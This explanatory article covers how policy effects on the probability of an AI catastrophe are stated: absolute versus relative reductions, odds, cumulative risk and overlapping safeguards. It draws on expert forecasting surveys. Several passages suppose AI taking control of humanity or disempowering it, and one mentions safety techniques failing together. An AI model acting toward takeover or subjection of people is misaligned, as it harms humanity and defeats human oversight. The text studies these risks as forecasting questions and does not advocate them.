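# Absolute and relative reductions in the probability of an AI catastrophe attributed to policies

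## What does it mean to say that a policy lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe?

In forecasting research, an AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence kills a large share of humanity or does damage from which humanity never recovers. No such event has happened, so researchers cannot calculate its probability from past cases and instead ask AI experts and experienced forecasters to estimate it. Policies such as mandatory safety testing or a deliberate slowdown of AI development aim to lower the probability of a catastrophe. People state the effect either in absolute terms, as percentage points, or in relative terms, as the share of the original risk that the policy would remove.

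Two people can agree that a policy would halve the risk of catastrophe this century and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Suppose one puts the risk without the policy at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Halving the risk removes 10 percentage points (one chance in ten) by the first estimate and 0.06 of a point (roughly one chance in 1,700) by the second. If they also agree about how bad the catastrophe would be and what the policy costs, and both think that cost is worth paying only for a reduction of at least one percentage point, the first will support the policy and the second will oppose it.

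The policy is imaginary, but the two starting points are the final median forecasts of two real groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about large risks, brought the groups together in 2023 to argue about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Each group had eleven members, so each median is one member's forecast.

### Measures of a reduction

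The *baseline risk*, p0, is the probability a person gives to the catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy. The *risk with the policy*, or residual risk, p1, is the probability the same person gives if the policy goes ahead. If p0 is 10% and p1 is 8%, then out of a hundred imagined futures, ten end in catastrophe without the policy and eight with it.

| Measure | Formula | Value when 10% falls to 8% |
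|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | p0 − p1 | 2 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 1 − p1/p0 | 20% |
| Risk ratio | p1/p0 | 0.8 |
| Odds ratio | [p1/(1 − p1)] ÷ [p0/(1 − p0)] | about 0.78 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, and an 8% risk has odds of 2 to 23. The odds ratio of the second to the first is 18/23, or about 0.78. This is close to the risk ratio of 0.8, because the two ratios are always close when both probabilities are small. Forecasters sometimes measure very small changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The absolute reduction from 10% to 8% is 200 basis points.

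The risk ratio and the relative reduction carry the same information, since each is one minus the other. Neither gives the absolute reduction without the baseline. In everyday language, "the policy cuts the risk by 2%" could mean a fall from 10% to 8% or from 10% to 9.8%, and the first reduction is ten times as large as the second. Using "percentage points" for a difference between two probabilities and "percent" for a share of the baseline avoids this ambiguity.

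### The event and the date

None of these measures means much until the probability has a defined event and a deadline attached. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, traces this rule to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many expert predictions were too vague for anyone to hold their makers to account. Tetlock's answer was to tie each forecast to something objective, set a date and wait. (Waiting is a poor test, as Harford remarks, when the forecast is that everyone dies.)

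Public talk about AI risk often leaves out the event, the deadline or both. People usually give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI brings about some doomsday. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people mean literal extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The estimates Scribner collects range from 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, through about 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, down to that of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people disagree about AI, but they may also be answering different questions, and we can't tell from the numbers alone how much each contributes to the spread. Harford quotes a better-specified estimate from the Anthropic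 researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, which includes an event and a deadline but no upper bound.

Researchers mostly use one of three events, of which extinction is the narrowest. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, counted any fall of the human population below 5,000 as extinction. It also asked about a "catastrophe", defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The third event, "existential catastrophe", covers extinction and outcomes in which some people survive but humanity's prospects are destroyed. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Rosenberg and colleagues used a much stricter definition, under which it means either extinction or a collapse in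 which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, continuously for at least a million years.

An existential catastrophe can happen without the 10% event, and the reverse is also true. If AI took control and left everyone alive in permanent subjection, that would probably be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but it would not meet the 10% threshold. A disaster that killed a seventh of humanity would meet the threshold, but it would not be existential under Ord's definition if humanity fully recovered. This difference affects how forecasts should be read. One participant in the 2023 project lowered their baseline after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", but it is far from clear that they had become less worried about AI.

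The same group can give very different probabilities depending on how a catastrophe is defined. The tournament included superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives their median probability as 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100. A policy that halved both would lower the first by about 1.1 percentage points and the second by 0.19 percentage points.

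A lower threshold for catastrophe raises the baseline much further. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in 2026 the institute's panel of AI experts gave a median probability of 62% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a median of 2% that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a separate study from late 2025, asked 272 experts about outcomes on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years under business as usual. Readers who saw these outcomes described only as "catastrophic", without the thresholds, would think the experts were extremely pessimistic.

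The deadline also affects the probability, because an event is at least as likely to happen by a later date as by an earlier one. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, more than 200 times as high.

### How far baselines spread

The table gives median probabilities for an event caused by AI. A dash means that the study's main question had no such deadline.

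| Group and year | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| "Skeptics", 2023 project | Existential catastrophe (strict) | – | – | 0.12% |
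| "Concerned", 2023 project | Existential catastrophe (strict) | – | – | 20% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The 2022 tournament's forecasts closed before GPT-4 came out, so they are out of date as a guide to what anyone believes about AI, but they are still useful for the pattern of disagreement. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio was about 37 for extinction by 2050 and about 8 for extinction by 2100. The two groups were therefore furthest apart, in proportion, on the near dates, where both thought extinction very unlikely. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants spent four months trading arguments, with incentives to make them persuasive, and that neither group materially changed the other's views.

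The institute set up the 2023 project to find out why. It recruited eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a knowledge of AI. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

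That leaves a factor of about 167 between the medians. The organisers picked these people because they disagreed, so the figure shows how far apart informed people can be, not how much two experts usually differ. The factor also depends on the choice of average. The final means, 23.8% and 0.46%, differ by a factor of about 52. Answers also varied widely within each group. The skeptics' final answers ran from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group's ran from 2.4% to 55%. The most worried skeptic was much closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to the skeptics' own median.

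The gap also shrinks when the event is defined more broadly. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, Rosenberg and colleagues found medians of 32% and 1%, a factor of 32. For a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred on one question can therefore give similar estimates on another. A policy that halved the risk would then lower both estimates by a similar number of percentage points.

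More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a disaster, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), published by the institute, gives the experts' medians as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. It also reports somewhat higher forecasts for 2050 and 2100 from AIRO, the institute's dashboard of predictions by AI models. The fall from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026 is weak evidence that experts changed their minds, because different experts were answering slightly different questions.

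Some people doubt that such estimates should be used in calculations at all. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving them is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a more technical objection. If you know that a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, and a single number hides that you don't know how many stars there are. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, and it favours methods that report both ends of the range. However, *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, argues that imprecise and contested expert probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to using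 them when a choice cannot be avoided and doing nothing is one of the options. Both points seem right. A baseline can be given as a range, which makes every measure in the first table a range too.

People with very different baseline estimates can still agree about policy. One of the skeptics in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response, because both are far too high. That position is coherent as long as the smaller reduction possible from a 1% baseline is still worth the policy's cost.

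### Conditional and causal estimates

Most published forecasts include a guess about future policy, so they are not strictly baselines. A person asked for the probability of catastrophe by 2100 has to guess what governments will do in the meantime. If forecasters give the policy a probability q of adoption, and if they would learn nothing else about the danger from its adoption, their overall forecast is q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0. With the 10% and 8% of the earlier example and an even chance of adoption, the forecast is 9%, which lies between the baseline and the residual risk. For example, six of the concerned participants in 2023 lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation in the EU and the US.

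A few people do state a proper baseline, one that makes clear which policy is absent. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports one example. Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote in November 2026 that the chance of AI destroying or disempowering humanity before the end of 2030 was about even "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown".

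A *conditional forecast*, a probability given on the assumption that some condition holds, does not necessarily estimate what the condition causes. Asking separately for the probability of catastrophe with and without a policy can therefore give a misleading estimate of the policy's effect. Governments may adopt a policy because danger has already become visible, in which case its adoption is evidence of higher risk even if the policy works. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out to be high-risk or low-risk, and that without the policy the probability of catastrophe is 18% in the first case and 2% in the second, or 10% on average. The policy removes a fifth of the risk in either case, so it would lower the average to 8%. Suppose also that governments adopt it nine times in ten if AI is high-risk and one time in ten if it is low-risk. A forecaster who hears that the policy has passed will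 conclude that AI is probably high-risk, and should answer 13.1%. One who hears that it has not passed should answer 3.6%. Subtracting one from the other makes a useful policy look as if it adds 9.5 percentage points of risk. The same method can also overstate a policy's benefit, because a government that passes one strict law may also take many other precautions, and the forecast then credits the law with their effects.

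This problem arises in practice because forecasters do expect policy to follow danger. The Forecasting Research Institute records that some members of the 2026 panel predicted, in their written reasons, that warning events would lead to protective mandates before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The wording of a question determines whether the answers reflect only the policy's effect or also what its adoption reveals about the danger. In the 2023 project, the organisers asked for the probability of existential catastrophe given that some other event had occurred by 2030. That suited their purpose, which was to find early signs that would change people's minds, because a sign is useful for the information it provides. Someone who wants p0 and p1 for a policy has to exclude that information. One way is to ask the forecaster to picture two worlds that are identical until the day of the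 decision, when the government adopts the policy in only one of them, and to give the probability of catastrophe in each.

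## Why does the same proportional effect give such different absolute changes?

Once a forecaster has given a probability for each of the two worlds, one line of algebra connects the absolute reduction with the relative one. The relative reduction, r, is 1 − p1/p0. Multiplying both sides by p0 gives

p0 − p1 = p0 × r

The absolute reduction is the baseline risk times the relative reduction. If two people agree on the relative reduction, their absolute reductions differ by the same factor as their baselines. For the median skeptic and the median concerned participant in 2023, that factor is about 167, whether the policy removes half of the risk or a hundredth of it.

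Doctors have the same problem with drugs. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviews of medical evidence, points out that a risk ratio of 0.75 could mean a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. Many doctors prefer the "number needed to treat", which is one divided by the absolute reduction. *The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995) notes that a doctor can calculate it for a patient at any baseline risk, provided the relative reduction is the same at every baseline. For an AI policy that halves the risk, the number would count imagined worlds instead of patients. The policy would have to be adopted in 10 worlds to prevent one catastrophe, on average, at a baseline of 20%, and in about 1,700 at 0.12%.

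People who disagree widely about the danger can still agree about r if the catastrophe needs several things to go wrong in turn and the policy acts on only one of them. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) write the risk of extinction from a given threat as c × g × e, where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Suppose these are 40%, 50% and 10%, for a total of 2%. Halving any one of them halves the total to 1%. But taking ten percentage points off one of them lowers the total by 0.5 points if that factor is c, 0.4 if it is g, and the full 2 if it is e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they can halve each factor, rather than how many points they can take off it.

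In the 2023 project, both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. If only such AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median for such AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe once it exists, which is 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. (These figures are calculated from group medians, so they need not match any one participant's view.) A treaty that halved the chance of anyone building such AI would lower that chance by about 45 percentage points in both groups' estimates. It would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.06 points for the skeptics and 10 points for the concerned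 group, because the groups disagree about how likely a catastrophe is once such AI exists.

### Halving the risk and halving the odds

"Halving" can also refer to the odds, and at high baselines that is a much weaker claim.

| Baseline risk | Reduction if the risk halves | Reduction if the odds halve | Share of the baseline that a one-point cut removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.06 points | 0.06 points | impossible |
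| 2% | 1 point | 0.99 points | 50% |
| 20% | 10 points | 8.9 points | 5% |
| 90% | 45 points | 8.2 points | 1.1% |

A risk of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. Halving those odds gives 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. A risk of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and halving those gives 1 to 8, or about 11%. In general, halving the odds turns a baseline probability of p0 into p0/(2 − p0). When p0 is tiny, the denominator is almost exactly 2, so the risk almost halves too.

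The link between the two ratios is

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p0)/(1 − p1)

The odds ratio equals the risk ratio multiplied by (1 − old risk)/(1 − new risk). When the risk falls from 2% to 1%, this last factor is 0.98/0.99, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. When the risk falls from 90% to 45%, the factor is 0.10/0.55, so halving the risk divides the odds by eleven. Higgins and colleagues warn that people who read an odds ratio as a risk ratio overstate a treatment's effect, especially when the risk is above about 20%. With a 90% baseline and an odds ratio of 0.5, someone who made this mistake would expect the risk to fall by 45 percentage points, but it would fall by about 8.

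Statisticians often work with the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a fixed number then becomes adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, describes how this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one. The whole range from 0.7% to 99.3% fits between −5 and 5, and everything rarer or more certain lies beyond. A small shift in log-odds changes the probability by approximately

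p × (1 − p) × shift

The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where it equals a quarter. A log-odds shift of 0.1, which cuts the odds by just under a tenth, lowers a 50% risk by about 2.5 points, a 20% risk by 1.6, a 90% risk by 0.9 and a 2% risk by 0.2. Dividing the formula by p gives the relative reduction, (1 − p) times the shift, so the same shift removes almost a tenth of a very small risk but only a hundredth of a 90% risk. Halving the odds is a larger shift, 0.69, and gives its largest absolute reduction, 17 points, at a baseline of about 59%.

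We can't learn how a real policy behaves from either column of reductions, because whether either ratio stays constant across baselines is an empirical question.

The last column of the table starts from a fixed number of percentage points and works backwards. Higgins and colleagues give a medical example of the impossible case. If a trial finds that a drug lowers a risk by ten percentage points, applying that result to patients who start at 7% gives them a probability of −3%. Someone whose baseline is 0.12% likewise cannot accept that a policy removes a full percentage point of risk. Anyone who claims that it does also implies a baseline of at least 1%, and a listener who disputes the claim may disagree only with that baseline.

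### Counting survival instead of catastrophe

A policy that halves a 90% risk of catastrophe raises the chance of avoiding it from 10% to 55%, which multiplies that chance by 5.5. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance from 80% to 90%, which multiplies it by only 1.125, and halving a 0.12% risk raises it from 99.88% to 99.94%, which multiplies it by 1.0006.

Higgins and colleagues explain that if you count survivals instead of deaths, the absolute difference keeps its size but changes sign, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. The risk ratio becomes a different number that you can't work out without the baseline. For example, doubling the chance of survival from 10% to 20% lowers the risk of death from 90% to 80%, a reduction of only a ninth.

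One rule of thumb is to calculate the ratio for whichever outcome is less likely. Most forecasters would then use the probability of catastrophe, but someone whose baseline probability of catastrophe is 90% would use the probability of survival. Two people following the rule could therefore describe the same policy with ratios that aren't directly comparable. Percentage points and odds ratios avoid this problem.

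### Slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a pair of forecasts that can illustrate the arithmetic, although they compare speeds of AI progress rather than policies. The institute asked about the same event as before, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The institute published the experts' medians for each scenario, and the ratios and differences in the table are calculated from them.

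| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute's headline was a "roughly 5x" increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 ratio is more than twice as large. The headline also omits that the absolute difference doubles between 2050 and 2100 while the ratio stays the same. The 2030 row has the highest ratio and the smallest difference, so a writer could use it to argue that fast progress is either especially dangerous in the short run or hardly matters.

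The ratio of 12.5 deserves little weight, because small changes in very small numbers can greatly change their ratio. If the slow-progress median for 2030 had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the ratio would have been 5, but the difference would still have been 0.8 percentage points.

Reading the table from right to left does not show that slowing AI down would remove 80% of the risk this century. AI might remain an assistant because it turned out to be harder to build than people expected, and that could make it less dangerous for reasons that no slowdown policy would reproduce.

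### Combining several measures

Suppose the baseline is 20% and a government adopts three measures, each of which halves whatever risk the others leave. The risk falls to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, which is an eighth of the baseline. Risk ratios multiply:

p1 = p0 × RR1 × RR2 × RR3

Adding the absolute reductions from separate measures overstates their combined effect. Each of the three measures would remove 10 points on its own, which adds up to 30, more than the whole baseline. Together they remove 17.5 points. The reduction attributed to each measure also depends on the order of counting, with 10 points for the first and 2.5 for the last. Adding is a fair approximation only when the effects are small. For example, three measures that each remove 5% of the risk remove 14.3% together, close to the 15% that addition gives.

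In epidemiology, the shares of cases attributed to different causes of a disease usually add up to more than 100% when each cause is considered separately (Levine, 2007, *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*). If a heart attack required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts towards both shares. Similarly, safety testing and a slowdown could each be enough to prevent the same AI catastrophe.

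Overlap is easiest to see by counting futures. Out of 100 futures, 20 end in catastrophe, and each of two measures would avert 10 of those on its own. If they avert the same 10, adopting both leaves 10 catastrophes. If they avert different ones, adopting both leaves none. Multiplying the risk ratios gives 5, because it assumes that the second measure averts half of the catastrophes the first would avert and half of the rest. As a formula, the share of the baseline that both remove together is

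r1 + r2 − s

where s is the share that either measure would remove without the other. Adding assumes that s is zero, and multiplying assumes that it is r1 × r2. More overlap than that makes both methods too optimistic, and less overlap makes multiplication too pessimistic. Measures can also depend on each other. A licensing law without inspectors and inspectors without a law might each achieve nothing, yet together they might halve the risk, and neither method would predict it.

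Assuming that safeguards fail independently can greatly understate the risk. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, with disaster only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together. Even a 1% chance of some event that defeats all ten at once puts the risk at about 1%, a hundred million times the independent figure. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven ways they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and covers technical methods, but laws that rely on the same regulator or the same tests could plausibly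 fail together as well.

Engineers deal with this in layers of protection analysis, a method for estimating the risk of industrial accidents, by counting a safeguard as a protection layer only if it is independent of the others. *Applying the layers of protection analysis (LOPA) method* sets out this rule for high-containment biological laboratories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow both the spread of the disease and research on a treatment.

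At high baselines, measures that act on the odds can reduce risk by more together than the sum of their separate effects. Three measures that each halve the odds take a 90% risk to 82%, then 69%, then 53%. Each step removes more points than the one before, and the total reduction is 37 points, compared with 24.5 from adding the separate effects. A pessimist who judges each measure alone could therefore reject all three, even if there is good reason to want them as a package.

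The safest way to find the joint effect is to ask about it directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. By these medians, the two safeguards together remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, which is 68% of the total risk but 89% of the 0.95-point increase due to AI. Even for a joint estimate, it must therefore be clear which risk the percentage refers to.

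### From annual risk to risk over decades

The biosecurity figures cover a single year, while most forecasts of AI catastrophe run for decades. If the annual risk is a, and it stays the same every year, the risk of at least one such event in n years is

1 − (1 − a)^n

The next table applies this to the epidemic risk with and without the two safeguards. The experts gave estimates only for 2028, so the longer periods are illustrative.

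| Period | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.85 points | 68% |
| 10 years | 11.8% | 3.9% | 7.9 points | 67% |
| 50 years | 46.7% | 18.2% | 28.5 points | 61% |
| 100 years | 71.6% | 33.0% | 38.6 points | 54% |

The safeguards are equally effective in every row, but the absolute reduction over a century is 45 times the reduction over one year. The absolute reduction peaks at about 40 percentage points after roughly 133 years and then shrinks, because an epidemic becomes almost certain with or without the safeguards. For the same reason, the relative reduction falls throughout.

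"Halving the risk" can mean halving the total risk over a period or halving the risk in each year. If a forecaster puts the risk by 2100 at 90%, halving the total reduces it to 45%. Halving the risk in each year reduces the total only to about 68%, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the whole period rises from 10% to the square root of 10%, which is about 32%. At a baseline of 2%, both readings give a total risk of about 1%.

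Forecasters often reject the convenient assumption that annual risk is constant. In the rapid-progress scenario of the 2026 panel, the medians imply an annual risk of about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% between 2050 and 2100. If the earlier rate continued to the end of the century, the total would be 14%, not the 10% that the experts gave. When the two groups in the 2023 project considered a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly. A policy that halved annual risk, but only during this century, would therefore leave most of the skeptics' thousand-year risk in place.

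Uncertainty about the annual rate also affects the cumulative risk. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2.5%, it averages 1.25%, but the risk over 50 years is 36% rather than the 47% in the table. A zero rate removes the risk entirely, while doubling the rate from 1.25% to 2.5% less than doubles the risk, because part of the increase falls in years after the first disaster.

With no end date, the same proportional cut can bring a larger gain when the baseline risk is lower. Howes considers a policy that permanently halves an annual risk of extinction, p. Humanity's expected survival time rises from 1/p years to 2/p, a gain of 1/p. At an annual risk of 50%, the policy removes 25 percentage points and adds two years, while at 1% it removes half a point and adds a hundred years. Howes is unsure that this is the right model, and it assumes the policy keeps working for as long as humanity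 lasts.

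## How have studies asked experts about policy effects, and what did they find?

The wording of a survey question determines which measures of a policy's effect readers can calculate from the answers. In the table, "all four" means the absolute reduction, the relative reduction, the risk ratio and the odds ratio.

| Question format | Example | Measures the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of probabilities | What is the risk with the policy, and what is it without? | All four |
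| Risk under several scenarios | What is the risk if governments do nothing, pass a weak law or pass a strict one? | All four, for any two scenarios |
| Percentage change | By what percentage would the policy reduce the risk? | Relative reduction and risk ratio |
| Rating or ranking | How effective is the policy, from 1 to 5? | None |

A pair of probabilities gives everything, as long as both come from the same person and refer to the same event and deadline. However, researchers sometimes compare the risk with the policy to the person's ordinary, unconditional forecast. That forecast already includes some chance that the policy goes ahead, so the comparison makes the policy look weaker than it is. If u is the unconditional forecast and q is the chance of adoption, rearranging the earlier formula for such a forecast gives the true baseline:

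p0 = (u − q × p1)/(1 − q)

provided that adoption would reveal nothing else about the danger. Suppose a forecaster says 10% overall and 8% with the policy, and thinks there is an even chance of adoption. The baseline is then 12%, so the policy removes 4 percentage points, or a third of the risk. The simple comparison gives only 2 points, or a fifth. The error is small for policies that are unlikely to pass.

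When a study asks experts for the probability of a catastrophe under several scenarios, readers must choose which two to compare, and the scenarios often differ in more than the policy. If a study instead asks for the percentage change, people who refuse to estimate the probability itself may still be willing to say that a law would reduce it by a quarter. But nobody can convert that answer into percentage points without a baseline from the same person, and some people who answer "10%" will mean ten percentage points.

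Ratings and rankings may not put policies in order of how much risk they remove, because people can want a policy for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts to rank policies by how much they wanted them carried out. On average, the experts ranked a treaty banning nuclear tests slightly above limits on AI in nuclear command systems. Yet the median expert expected the treaty to cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 10% and the AI limits to cut it by 20%.

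### Forecasts for specific policies

The nuclear study also collected probabilities, and its design is the most comparable outside AI. Williams and colleagues recruited 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years, and asked for the probability of one by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A second survey, which all but three of the participants completed, asked whether and how that forecast would change under each of six policies, and under all six together. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

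In the second survey, the organisers told participants to count only what a policy would cause. For example, participants could credit an arms control treaty with reducing arsenals, but not with the better relations that its signing would show already existed.

This wording doesn't specify whether participants gave a new probability or a percentage change, but Williams and colleagues almost certainly asked for probabilities and calculated the changes afterwards. The report's charts plot individual forecasts before and after a policy. Its relative changes also cover two fewer experts than its absolute changes, because two experts had put the unconditional probability of catastrophe at zero, and a relative change from zero is undefined. If participants had stated percentage changes directly, those two could have answered too.

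The next table gives the experts' medians. Its last column multiplies each relative reduction by the median forecast of 5%, as a reader who saw only the headline figures might do.

| Policy | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction × 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis hotline for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 0.85 points | 1.25 points |
| Reviews of accident risks by every nuclear-armed state | 20% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
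| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban | 10% | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Treaty against producing new weapons material | 9% | 0.01 points | 0.45 points |
| All six together | 50% | 2 points | 2.5 points |

The last two columns differ, by a factor of about 45 for the treaty on weapons material, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to another. For example, Ann might have a baseline of 0.1% and expect a treaty to remove 20% of it, Ben might have a baseline of 5% and expect no effect, and Cara might have a baseline of 20% and expect a cut of 10%. Their median baseline is 5% and their median relative reduction is 10%, which multiply to 0.5 percentage points. But their absolute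 reductions are 0.02, 0 and 2 points, with a median of 0.02. Readers can't convert one kind of median into the other, so a study has to publish both, as this one did.

The medians also conflict on how much the six policies overlap. The separate relative reductions add up to 94% of the risk, and multiplying the six risk ratios gives a reduction of 65%, but the median expert expected only 50% from the whole bundle, which suggests considerable overlap. The six absolute reductions, however, add up to 2.01 percentage points, almost exactly the 2 points for the bundle, which suggests no overlap. Resolving the conflict would require comparing each expert's answer for the bundle with the same expert's six separate answers.

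The median superforecaster expected the bundle to reduce the risk by 42%, or 0.3 percentage points. About 8% of the experts expected the risk to rise if the US president lost sole authority over a launch. People who took this view argued that the change would slow the American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence. Respondents could not have given that answer on a scale from "ineffective" to "very effective".

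All these figures compare a policy with the participant's unconditional forecast. The median expert gave the hotline a 15% chance of adoption, so by the formula above, a 25% cut from the unconditional forecast is about a 28% cut from the probability without the hotline. For an AI law that forecasters expected to pass, the correction would be much larger. The first nuclear survey avoided this problem by asking participants for the probability of catastrophe both if an event, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, happened and if it did not. An ideal study of AI policy would ask both questions and, like the second survey, tell participants to count only causal effects.

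Williams and colleagues also asked experts how much giving a nonprofit $500 million to get a policy adopted would raise the chance of adoption. For the hotline, the experts' median estimate of that chance rose from 15% without the money to 25% with it. Funding that raises the chance by ten percentage points achieves, on average, only a tenth of the reduction in risk that the policy would bring.

The experts may have been too optimistic. The report acknowledges that its list of policies leaned towards the "dove" side of the debate. The organisers drew the list partly from proposals by arms control groups and think tanks, and looked for participants on the staff pages of some of the same organisations. Many experts may therefore have been judging ideas already popular in their own field. Experts with more years of experience tended to expect smaller effects.

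#### AI and biological weapons

The most specific forecasts of AI policy effects come from the survey described earlier, in which 46 experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the survey's design. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute also surveyed 22 top generalist forecasters, whose results were similar. Participants estimated the annual risk first without assuming any scenario, then under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do. They also estimated the risk if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, with and without safeguards.

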